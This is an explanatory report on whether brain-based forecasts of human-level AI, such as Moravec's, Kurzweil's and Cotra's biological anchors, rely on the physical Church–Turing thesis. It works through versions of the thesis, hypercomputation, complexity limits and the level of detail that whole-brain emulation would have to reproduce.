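# Whether brain-based forecasts of human-level AI depend on the physical Church–Turing thesis

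## Brain-based forecasts and the idea of simulating a brain

A brain-based forecast of human-level AI uses the human brain as a measure of how much computing power a machine would need. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to match a brain, then uses the cost of computation and how fast it is falling to predict when somebody could afford that amount. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made forecasts of this kind from the 1970s onwards. The best known of the early 2020s was the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when training an AI as large as a brain would become affordable.

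Forecasting in this way requires an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, and assumes that such a number exists. This approach could fail in two ways. Some process in the brain might do work that no digital computer can do, however powerful. Or a computer could do the same work, but only with more operations than anybody will ever be able to pay for, so the number would exist but be useless for setting a date. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) supplied the brain estimate on which Cotra drew. It assumes that a powerful enough non-quantum computer can perform any cognitive task a brain can, and notes that some people dispute this, but does not argue for it. The usual reason for assuming it is the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised digital computer) can compute everything a physical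 system computes, or does, with no limit on time or memory. It is not obvious how much the forecasts depend on that thesis, or what would happen to their dates if it failed for brains.

Researchers still use estimates of the brain's computation. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's preferred figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to gauge how many digital minds there could be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares AI training runs with Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime of learning. The research group Epoch AI credits Moravec and Cotra with inspiring the link between computing power and the share of tasks machines can take over in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation would affect the economy.

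### Neurons and floating-point operations

Neurons are cells that send and receive electrical and chemical signals. A human brain has about 1e11 of them; one count that Carlsmith cites came to 86 billion. Each neuron keeps different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions on the two sides of its outer membrane, which produces a membrane voltage. When this voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down a long fibre, the axon, to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The strength of the push varies between synapses and changes with the history of activity on both sides. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 1e14 to 1e15, the range that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives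 for the cortex. Neurons also signal in other ways, including through chemicals that diffuse more widely, direct electrical junctions and weak electric fields, and nobody yet knows how much of this a model would have to include.

A computer's work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does per second. Brains do not do this kind of arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain is a conversion into a computer's terms. Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to match a brain's performance on tasks, whatever the brain itself is doing, and this report uses "brain FLOP/s" in that sense from here on. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* reports that most published figures lie between 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s, and attributes the hundredfold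 spread to the lack of a canonical answer to how much computation a brain does.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that memory and the links between chips, rather than raw processing power, are now the main hardware limits on simulations at the scale of a mammal's brain. Carlsmith's figures are for arithmetic speed and assume adequate memory and bandwidth, so they do not translate directly into a particular machine.

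### The first hardware forecasts

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) described how his estimates had changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and arrived at about 1e12 operations per second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could then do. The orthodox view, held by his adviser John McCarthy, was that existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In the 1980s Moravec turned to the retina, because computer vision programs already did something similar. He gave the calculation in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). A retina reports about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each, which makes 1e9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large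 as the retina, so he reasoned that it should take about 1e14 instructions per second. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to reach that by about 2030.

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing what happens inside a neuron. But it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and the same kind of work. Someone who suspects that the cortex does something special will not accept multiplying the retina's figure by 100,000.

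Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, counted connections instead. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result is 2e16 calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2023. He added that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move the date by relatively few years, because computing power per dollar was growing exponentially. He reckoned that a hundredfold error would move it by about six years. This is a good reply to critics who think the estimate is a hundred times too low, but not to those who think no number of calculations would be enough.

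Moravec's price forecast was fairly accurate. In the 1980s he predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 1e13 operations per second by 2020 or 2030, and by 2020, on Carlsmith's figures, a single graphics processor at about that price performed roughly 1e14 FLOP/s. But there was no program for it that could do what people do. Kurzweil had called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and both he and Moravec offered further arguments about where the software would come from. Cotra's method partly quantifies the software problem, because training uses computation to produce software.

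### From a brain to a date

Forecasters differ a good deal in their figures and much less in the order of their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Decide what about the brain a machine has to match. For most of these forecasts it is performance on tasks: given the same inputs, outputs as good as a person's.

2. Estimate brain FLOP/s. An assumption about simulability enters here, and it has two parts: a digital computer can do whatever matters in the brain, and it can do so without an astronomical number of operations.

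3. Turn brain FLOP/s into the computation needed to run an AI or to train one. Running it takes something near the brain figure, perhaps with a margin; Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a brain. Training takes far more. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions used about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and about 1e19 FLOP, a billion times as much, to learn how. The forecaster assumes at this step that some program within the budget can do the tasks and that training, or some other method, will find it.

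4. Put a price on that computation. The price trends are those of ordinary digital chips, so the forecaster also assumes that ordinary digital chips are the right kind of machine. If the brain depended on quantum computation, and nothing else would do the job, the trend to follow would be the price of quantum computers.

5. Find the year in which the price meets what somebody is willing to spend. This is a matter of economics, and no further assumption about brains comes in.

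Cotra's figure for a human lifetime shows how the third step depends directly on the second. If a brain is counted as performing 1e15 FLOP/s, it performs 1e24 FLOP in 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* attributes this total to Cotra. If the FLOP/s estimate were a thousand times higher, the total would also be a thousand times higher.

Even the very large estimates at the far end of the list can yield a date. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, put the cost of training a model ten times the size of a brain on the hardest and longest tasks at around a million trillion dollars in 2021 prices. Cotra still projected that cheaper computing, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make this affordable within decades. Karnofsky says openly that this assumes computing power is the bottleneck, so that if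 people could pay for the computation, the AI would probably follow. That assumption can fail for reasons unrelated to the physics of neurons, for instance because nobody can set up enough practice attempts at the task. Cotra's best-documented error so far was instead to underestimate how fast better algorithms would cut the computation needed. This is the main reason her median date in the 2050s now looks much too late, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains.

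### Turing machines

Computer scientists study what a digital computer could do in principle by reasoning about the Turing machine, an idealised device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Its program is a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Two rules are enough to make a machine write alternating 0s and 1s on a blank tape for ever. In state A, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B; in state B, it writes 1, moves right and enters state A. A few more rules give a machine that adds. Turing also showed that a single *universal* machine can imitate any other Turing machine by following a coded description of it. A modern computer is universal in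 this sense, within the limits of its time and memory.

A function is computable if some Turing machine would eventually compute it, however much tape and time the machine needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* notes that some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. A proof that a brain is computable would therefore not show whether 1e15 FLOP/s, or 1e50, is enough to compute it.

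The definition is broad, but some problems fall outside it. Turing proved that no Turing machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. In fact, most functions on whole numbers can't be computed by any Turing machine. Each machine has a finite description, so one could in principle list all the machines, but there are too many functions to list. This leaves open whether anything in nature computes a function that no Turing machine can. For a forecaster, the answer determines whether any amount of computation by a Turing machine would be enough to simulate a brain.

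### Outputs and internal causes

A computer simulates a physical system by working through a mathematical model of it in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) gives the example of a severe storm. The equations treat the air as a continuous fluid; the program cuts space into small cells and time into short intervals, and works out each new state of the cells from the one before. The result approximates the equations and does not solve them exactly. A neuron allows the same treatment: the program stores its membrane voltage and, many times a second, calculates a new value from the old one and from whatever spikes have just arrived. The cost is then roughly

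FLOP/s = number of parts × steps per second × FLOP per part per step.

In round numbers, simulating a brain with 1e14 synapses at a thousand steps per second and ten FLOP per synapse per step would take 1e18 FLOP/s. If the simulation had to model molecules instead of synapses, all three factors would change, and the number of parts would be far larger.

A system can be modelled on a computer without being a computer itself. Programs predict the behaviour of rivers and planets, but this does not imply that either one computes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) explains. Forecasters can therefore stay neutral on whether the brain is a computer. Carlsmith does so, since his estimates require a computer to be capable of the brain's tasks but do not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP.

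Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford distinguishes two kinds of copy, and Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction. A *simulation*, in this narrow sense, matches a system's outputs, while an *emulation* matches them by reproducing the internal causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary will probably be plausible but made up, because the diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. An emulation of that brain would contain the memory or reveal that there was none.

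The roadmap also puts the distinction in symbols. Let a system have a state *x* that changes by a rule *f* in response to inputs *I*, and an output *O* that depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if *F* is also the same rule as *f* apart from a relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, even the weaker condition excludes chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow without limit, and as few as three connected neurons can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose a looser requirement, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour would then be indistinguishable in practice from one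 of the ways the brain itself might have behaved.

A machine built to write software or review scientific papers only has to get the outputs right, so its *F* can be anything. Whole-brain emulation aims to reproduce a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causal processes, so it needs *f*. People who ask whether a computer can "simulate" any physical process usually use the word in the wide sense, which covers both matching outputs and reproducing internal processes.

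Three easily confused claims about brains underlie the forecasts. The computability claim is that a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory could compute whatever in the brain matters for behaviour. The efficient-simulation claim is that a classical (non-quantum) computer can simulate what matters in the brain at a cost people could afford. The task claim is that some digital program people could afford to run can do the tasks a brain does, whether or not it works like a brain.

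## The versions of the Church–Turing thesis and what each would imply

People who think a computer could do whatever a brain does often cite "the Church–Turing thesis", but several claims share that name. The original concerns what people can work out on paper. Later versions concern machines or all physical systems, and some of these also limit how much slower the simulating computer may be. An argument that works for one version can fail for another, so each needs its own definition before anyone applies it to brains.

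### Calculation by rule

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed the original thesis in the mid-1930s. The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could obtain by an *effective method*, such as long multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for an effective method. It has a finite number of exact instructions, it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, a person could carry it out with only paper and pencil, and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity.

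In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations, and Turing designed his machine as an idealised model of one. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Nobody has found a counterexample, and several definitions of computability that looked very different, including Church's, turned out to cover exactly the same functions. Turing still thought the arguments for it fell short of mathematical proof, and he described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

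The original Church–Turing thesis applies to functions that are already computable in the intuitive sense, and the evidence for it does not concern neurons. To apply it to the brain, one would first have to show that the brain's functions are of that sort. Someone recognising a face is not following written instructions, and whether their neurons are doing something equivalent is disputed. The philosopher John Searle nevertheless wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds similar reasoning in John von Neumann and in later philosophers, and calls it the Church–Turing fallacy, a name that comes from the philosopher Jack Copeland.

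### Machines and other physical systems

In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy distinguished Turing's thesis from the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that any machine can. He called this claim Thesis M and saw that it depends on physics. It is false for imaginary Newtonian machines with rigid rods of any length and messengers that can travel at any speed.

An *accelerating* Turing machine shows why speed matters. It takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for the second, a quarter for the third, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two moments. It can therefore determine whether any program ever halts, which no ordinary Turing machine can do for every program. The machine writes 0 on a chosen square, then simulates the program step by step, changing the 0 to a 1 only if the program halts. After two moments, the square holds the right answer, even if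 the program never halts.

Gandy then proved a more limited result. He assumed that a machine's basic parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of kinds, that signals have a top speed, and that each part changes only in response to its surroundings. A machine that fits these assumptions can calculate only what a Turing machine can. Gandy meant the result to cover deterministic machines that move between separate states. He excluded analogue machines, so the proof does not cover continuously varying quantities such as membrane voltage.

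Gualtiero Piccinini divides the physical Church–Turing thesis into a *modest* form, which concerns only what physical systems compute, and a *bold* form, which covers everything they do. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini 2011) defends the modest form, under which a process computes something only if people could use it to get answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computation in physical systems, a user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error and repeat the process. There must be a rule linking input to output that someone could state without mentioning the process. It must also be possible to build the device, and the device must not break down before it finishes.

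The bold form has some simple counterexamples. One is a sequence with a 1 for each second in which an atom in a radioactive sample decays and a 0 for each second in which none does. If decay is truly random and the sequence never ends, then with probability one no Turing machine can produce it, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs. This does not contradict the modest form, since nobody can use the sample to solve a problem chosen in advance.

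This kind of failure does not matter to forecasters. A program with a random-number generator can reproduce the statistics of atomic decay, even though it cannot predict when the next atom will decay. Matching the statistics is enough to meet Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The version of the thesis that best suits brains is therefore the bold form with approximation in place of exactness, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Copeland and the philosopher Oron Shagrir call this the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats its truth as an open question.

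The modest form is harder to apply because it doesn't specify which systems compute. As Piccinini points out, it implies that if the brain computes, it is not a hypercomputer (a device that computes functions no Turing machine can). Applying it to the brain therefore requires a separate argument that the brain computes.

### Deutsch's principle

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch stated his own physical version, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He pointed out that a Turing machine cannot do this perfectly, because the possible states of a system in classical physics form a continuum and a Turing machine has only discrete states. He therefore introduced a universal quantum computer, whose basic units can be in combinations of 0 and 1, and asserted without proof that it could simulate every finitely realisable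 system.

"Perfect" simulation in this sense requires the same outputs for the same inputs. Wolman (2015), in *Simulation Quantization*, notes that the internal behaviour of the two systems need not match. In the terms of Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, the principle implies that the brain can be simulated, but not that it can be emulated.

Deutsch's claim is about a quantum computer, so it does not directly show that an ordinary digital computer can simulate a brain. A Turing machine can compute every function that a standard quantum computer can, but it could need far more time or memory to do so. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) also raises the practical objection that the argument presupposes equations and a starting state for the brain that nobody can obtain.

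### Versions that limit the cost

Computer scientists usually judge a program's efficiency by how its number of steps grows with the size of the input, *n*. They call the program efficient if the number stays below some fixed power of *n*, such as n<sup>2</sup>, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2<sup>n</sup>. When *n* is 100, n<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

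The extended Church–Turing thesis applies this standard to simulation. In computer scientist Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if any hardware device can compute a function in time T(n), then a Turing machine can compute it with "at most polynomial overhead", meaning in time T(n)<sup>k</sup>, where *k* is a constant that depends on the problem. Other versions let the Turing machine make random choices. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) gives the form that complexity theorists rely on in proofs, in which all "reasonable" models of computation can simulate one another with polynomial overhead. Applied to physical processes, the thesis is an empirical claim, and new physics or a new kind of machine could disprove it.

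In the quantum version of the thesis, a quantum computer can efficiently compute anything that any device can compute efficiently. Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) obtain this version in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* by replacing the classical Turing machine with a quantum one.

Writers do not use these names consistently. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) treats the "Extended or Physical" thesis as one claim, about efficient simulation. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* lists "strong form" among the names for the extended thesis, but *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) uses "strong" for a claim about what digital computing can achieve at all. When an argument about brains cites the "strong" thesis, it is worth checking whether the writer means a version that limits computational overhead.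 The extended thesis implies the physical one, since a machine that cannot do something at all cannot do it with polynomial overhead, but the physical thesis does not imply the extended one.

### Hypercomputers and uncomputable waves

The best-known design for a hypercomputer relies on general relativity. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a traveller on one path would experience infinite time, while an observer on another path could reach, in finite time, a point that has the traveller's whole journey in its past. The observer sends a computer along the first path with instructions to send a signal if a certain program halts, then travels to that point. A signal will have arrived by then if and only if the program halts.

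Nobody knows whether our universe has this structure, although the region around a huge rotating black hole might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a computer that runs for ever will malfunction with probability one, and that the nearest suitable black hole is probably beyond our reach and that of our descendants. A working machine of this kind would refute the physical thesis, even in its modest form, and the extended thesis. The original thesis would be unaffected, because a clerk with a pencil still could not carry out the method. The design also limits what Gandy's proof establishes, because the machine would be discrete and deterministic in the ordinary sense but would not satisfy his assumptions.

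It would have no obvious consequences for brains. Neural mechanisms occupy a small region of space, and Piccinini sees little reason to believe they have access to such exotic resources.

Other proposed hypercomputers have similar problems. One could try to build something like an accelerating Turing machine by having a computer construct a smaller, faster copy of itself, which constructs another, and so on, but the copies can't keep shrinking because matter is made of atoms. The physicist Tien Kieu's scheme for using a quantum system to solve equations that no Turing machine can solve in general would require infinite precision, as would neural networks whose connection strengths are exact real numbers. Broersma and colleagues reviewed a range of such proposals and found that these tend to rely on physics known to be wrong, actual infinities, infinite precision, or help that is itself uncomputable.

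In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a different kind of counterexample, which involves no machine. They showed that a wave obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from conditions that a Turing machine can compute and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can simulate to every desired accuracy. It is still an open question whether those starting conditions are physically possible. If they are, the bold form is false, even in the version that requires only approximate simulation. The modest form would still hold unless someone could set up such a wave and use it to answer questions. A critic of brain-based forecasts would also need to show that such waves occur in neural tissue and that behaviour depends on their uncomputable features.

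A simulation of a brain could work perfectly well even if some questions about the brain's indefinite future had no computable answer. No program can decide, for every input, whether a universal Turing machine will halt, but imitating that machine step by step is easy. Similarly, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no program can decide, for every material of a certain idealised kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next one up. This does not imply that such a material is impossible to simulate.

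### Factoring on a quantum computer

Quantum computers raise a problem about how many steps a computation takes. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps by the method taught at school. Finding the prime factors of an *n*-digit number is much harder. The number of steps in the fastest known classical method grows roughly like 2 raised to the cube root of *n*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n* (Aaronson 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). In 1994 Peter Shor found a method for quantum computers whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

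Fast quantum factoring is compatible with the physical thesis, since a Turing machine can factor any number by trying every possible divisor, but it threatens the extended thesis. Broersma and colleagues report a belief among researchers that quantum computing has invalidated the extended thesis, though nobody has proved that fast classical factoring is impossible. The quantum version of the thesis is unaffected.

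This matters for brains only if neurons use quantum computation. If they do, simulating a brain on a classical computer might take exponentially more computation than the brain itself performs.

### A table of every conversation

Aaronson's essay also gives an example that separates computability from the resources a computation needs. Suppose someone decides whether another person has a mind by talking to them. Aaronson allows the two to exchange 1e20 bits first, which is generous, since people usually decide within seconds. In principle, a table could list every possible history of such a conversation and what one particular person would do next in each case. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass any conversation test that the person would pass. Because the table is finite, the program is computable, whatever neurons turn out to do.

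A table for conversations of up to 1e20 bits would need about 2^(1e20) entries, a number with some 30 billion billion digits. Aaronson cites a cosmological upper limit of roughly 1e122 bits for any observable process. Even at one bit per entry, the table would exceed that limit for conversations longer than about 405 bits, or around fifty characters of plain text.

Aaronson concludes that if something fundamental prevents computers from passing such a test, it lies outside computability theory. For any conversation of limited length, a suitable program trivially exists, since a lookup table of replies would do. The computability claim therefore gives weaker support to forecasts. A forecaster needs to know whether a program far smaller than the table exists.

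Aaronson describes the speculation that every program able to pass the Turing test needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so that a lookup table is more or less the best possible. If this were true, the brain would be doing something efficiently that no digital computer can, and the forecasts would fail even though the physical Church–Turing thesis held. Aaronson mentions no compelling evidence for the speculation, and thinks there would be little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it were true. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him a variation in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources. In that case a computer could simulate the brain efficiently, though perhaps not with any program people could ever write.

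### Why the physical thesis does not settle a forecast

The bold form of the physical thesis, with approximation allowed, implies the computability claim about brains, but it gives a forecaster no limit on the computing resources required.

The extended thesis comes closer, but polynomial overhead can also make a simulation impractical. In the earlier example, simulating a brain with 1e14 synapses required 1e18 FLOP/s. If each synapse's next state depended on the current state of every other synapse, with no shortcut available, the program would have to work through 1e28 pairs at every step, and the requirement would rise to 1e32 FLOP/s. A computer running at 1e18 FLOP/s would then need about three million years to simulate one second of brain activity. The extended thesis permits this growth in work per step from *n* to n<sup>2</sup>, and would also permit n<sup>3</sup>.

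The extended thesis is about how the resources needed for a simulation grow with the size of the system being simulated, while a human brain has one particular size. Aaronson gives the example of two programs, one taking n<sup>10000</sup> steps and the other 1.00000001<sup>n</sup>. The first counts as efficient and the second does not, but the second is faster until *n* reaches about 30 trillion. Aaronson defends this convention on the grounds that polynomial programs have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones impractical. That is a good reason to find the extended thesis encouraging, but it does not provide an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s.

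A brain-based forecast can be right even if the physical thesis is false, because the thesis covers every physical system and the forecast depends only on brains. If somebody built a hypercomputer near a black hole, the thesis would be false, but neurons would be as easy to simulate as before. Similarly, a quantum computer that factors numbers faster than any classical machine can would refute the extended thesis, but brains would be no harder to simulate, as long as they don't rely on the same kind of quantum computation.

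Most of the forecasts also depend only on the task claim, that some feasible digital program can do what people do. The efficient-simulation claim implies the task claim, since a feasible simulation of everything that matters in a brain would be such a program, but the converse does not hold. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, running on a digital computer, beat the human world champion four games to one, and nobody had simulated a Go player's neurons to make it. AlphaGo could do this even if the champion's brain relied on an uncomputable process.

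A critic who appeals to the limits of Turing machines therefore has to show that some physical process exceeds those limits, that it occurs in brains and matters for the tasks in question, and that programs have no other practical way to do those tasks.

### Does the extended thesis cover the brain?

Broersma and colleagues use the extended thesis to argue that a classical digital computer can, in principle, simulate the brain efficiently. They take the brain to be a physical information processor that obeys physical law, and infer that it must "essentially" be a classical analogue machine. They then apply a 1986 version of the extended thesis, under which a digital computer can simulate any finite analogue computer in time at most polynomial in the resources the analogue computer uses.

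The argument depends on the premise that the brain is classical. The brain could obey physical law without being classical, as quantum computers do, and the paper treats quantum computers as an exception to the extended thesis. It sets aside "far-fetched quantum-inspired models" of the brain without examining them. Anyone who takes such models seriously will want evidence about neurons before accepting the conclusion.

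One argument holds that the brain must be more powerful than digital computers because people solve problems that are uncomputable or (as far as anyone knows) have no efficient general solution. This confuses solving some cases of a problem with solving all of them. People can prove that certain programs halt, but there is no evidence that they can determine whether every program halts, and ordinary computers can also handle many of the individual cases.

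Even if its premise is granted, the argument supports only the conclusion that the simulation's overhead would not be exponential. A forecaster also needs to know whether the simulation would be practical. The paper adds that the simulation requires models of the relevant brain circuits and that polynomial overhead "is a different issue". It also suggests that some circuits may have to be built directly in hardware to get reasonable response times.

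The table below lists what would refute each version and which claim about brains that version supports. The versions can support the task claim only through the efficient-simulation claim.

| Thesis | What would refute it | Claim about brains it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Original thesis | A method a person could follow by rote, with results no Turing machine can compute | None |
| Physical thesis, modest form | A usable, reliable hypercomputer | Computability claim, if the brain computes |
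| Physical thesis, bold form (approximate) | A finite physical system that no Turing machine can simulate to the accuracy required | Computability claim |
| Deutsch's principle | A finitely realisable system that no quantum computer can simulate perfectly | Computability claim |
| Extended thesis | A device whose advantage over classical computers grows faster than any polynomial | Efficient-simulation claim, if the overhead is small enough |
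| Quantum version of the extended thesis | A device with the same kind of advantage over quantum computers | Efficient simulation on a quantum computer only |

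## Whole-brain emulation and the level of detail it must reproduce

To build a whole-brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain, turn the scan into a model of its parts, and run the model on a computer. An affordable emulation of a competent worker would prove the efficient-simulation claim, and the task claim along with it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out what would have to be true for emulation to work and how much computation it would take. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it after a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007 and called it a first draft.

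### Five computational assumptions

Sandberg and Bostrom call the physical Church–Turing thesis the basis for brain emulation, but only one of the five computational assumptions they list follows from it.

The *computability* claim holds that brain activity is Turing-computable or that, if it is not, the uncomputable aspects have no functionally relevant effect on behaviour. The second half makes the claim weaker than the physical thesis. Suppose a membrane voltage followed an uncomputable course from its hundredth decimal place onwards, and no spike ever depended on those digits. No Turing machine could then simulate the neuron to every desired accuracy, so the bold form of the physical thesis would be false even with approximation allowed. But an emulation without those digits would behave just as well. A critic who finds something uncomputable in the brain must therefore also show that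 it affects behaviour.

*Non-organicism* is the assumption that builders need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but need not understand the brain as a whole. If synchronised oscillations turn out to bind features into concepts, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the oscillations even if the builders did not know about them. This assumption concerns what people must know, so it is not part of the physical thesis or the efficient-simulation claim. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders would still need theories to recognise which data matter, and some grasp of higher-level phenomena to test the result.

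*Scale separation* is the claim that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller and still behave correctly. It is part of the efficient-simulation claim. A brain without such a level could still be computable, but only by a program that tracked its atoms, which would need too much computing power to run in practice.

*Component tractability* means that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately. Neither the physical thesis nor the efficient-simulation claim guarantees this, because a synapse could follow a simple, computable rule that no experiment had yet revealed. Similarly, in Kalai's variation on Aaronson's speculation, an efficient program exists but people cannot find it.

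*Simulation tractability* means that people could in practice build a computer that can run the model. This is the efficient-simulation claim applied to one level of detail.

How closely an emulation must match a brain depends on its purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that reproduces a particular person's memories and skills, and they list the ability to fill a human job separately. Only that last ability matters for forecasts of human-level AI.

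### Lasers, turbulence and brains

When large and small processes differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time, the large ones no longer depend on the details of the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which atoms and an oscillating electromagnetic field interact to produce patterns of light, called modes, that grow and decay. A program can predict the modes accurately without representing a single atom. Similarly, electric currents carry the bits in a computer, but a program that imitates an old computer on a new one tracks only the bits.

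Turbulent fluids lack this gap between scales. Whirls of many sizes affect one another, and Sandberg and Bostrom hold that nobody can predict the large-scale flow without simulating the smallest scale as well. This makes the flow harder to simulate, but its equations are still computable. A brain that resembled a turbulent fluid would therefore cast doubt on the efficient-simulation claim but not on the computability claim.

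Emulation requires less than the laser example might suggest. The model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so small processes can disturb large ones as long as the disturbance amounts to noise.

In an experiment published in 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht found that stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions. This counts against models that average over thousands of neurons. It is weak evidence that an emulation must include detail smaller than a neuron, because a model that contained individual neurons could reproduce the effect.

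Sandberg and Bostrom suggest two likely cut-offs for the detail an emulation must reproduce. One is the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and connection strengths might replace the detailed chemistry. The other lies between modelling single molecules and modelling only their concentrations. They think it less likely that a model could stop at minicolumns, small columns of neurons in the cortex. They write that emulation would be infeasible if no level between the atom and the whole brain worked. To find the cut-off, they propose building models of the same piece of tissue at several resolutions and comparing each with the tissue to see how much detail can be removed before the behaviour changes.

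### The ladder of levels

John Fiala, a workshop participant, proposed eleven levels of emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. Higher-numbered levels include more detail. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain in real time. They give no FLOP/s figure for levels 1 and 2, which model mental functions and brain regions, or for level 11, which models quantum interactions.

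| Level | Finest detail in the model | Number of items | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e13 connections | 100 | 1e15 |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and changing synapses | 1e15 connections | 1,000 | 1e18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of neurons | 1e15 compartments | 10,000 | 1e22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 1e18 | 10,000 | 1e25 |
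| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 1e19 | 10,000 | 1e26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 1e20 | 10,000 | 1e27 |
| 9 | Positions of complexes inside the cell | 1e21 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 1e25 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

The length of the time step can affect the computation required more than the number of parts does. Level 10 requires 1e13 times as much computation as level 9. More parts account for a factor of 1e4, and shorter steps account for the other 1e9, since simulating single molecules requires steps of 1e-15 seconds. All the figures are rough. At level 4, for example, updating 1e15 connections a thousand times a second, at ten FLOP per update, requires 1e19 FLOP/s, ten times the total that Sandberg and Bostrom give.

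At finer levels of detail, the parts of a brain are easier to understand (component tractability), but the whole is harder to simulate (simulation tractability). Physicists understand the mechanics of molecules well, but nobody can run a model of every molecule in a brain. A model made of brain regions would need little computing power, but scientists would have to know what each region computes. Emulation needs a level at which scientists understand the parts and have enough computing power to simulate them.

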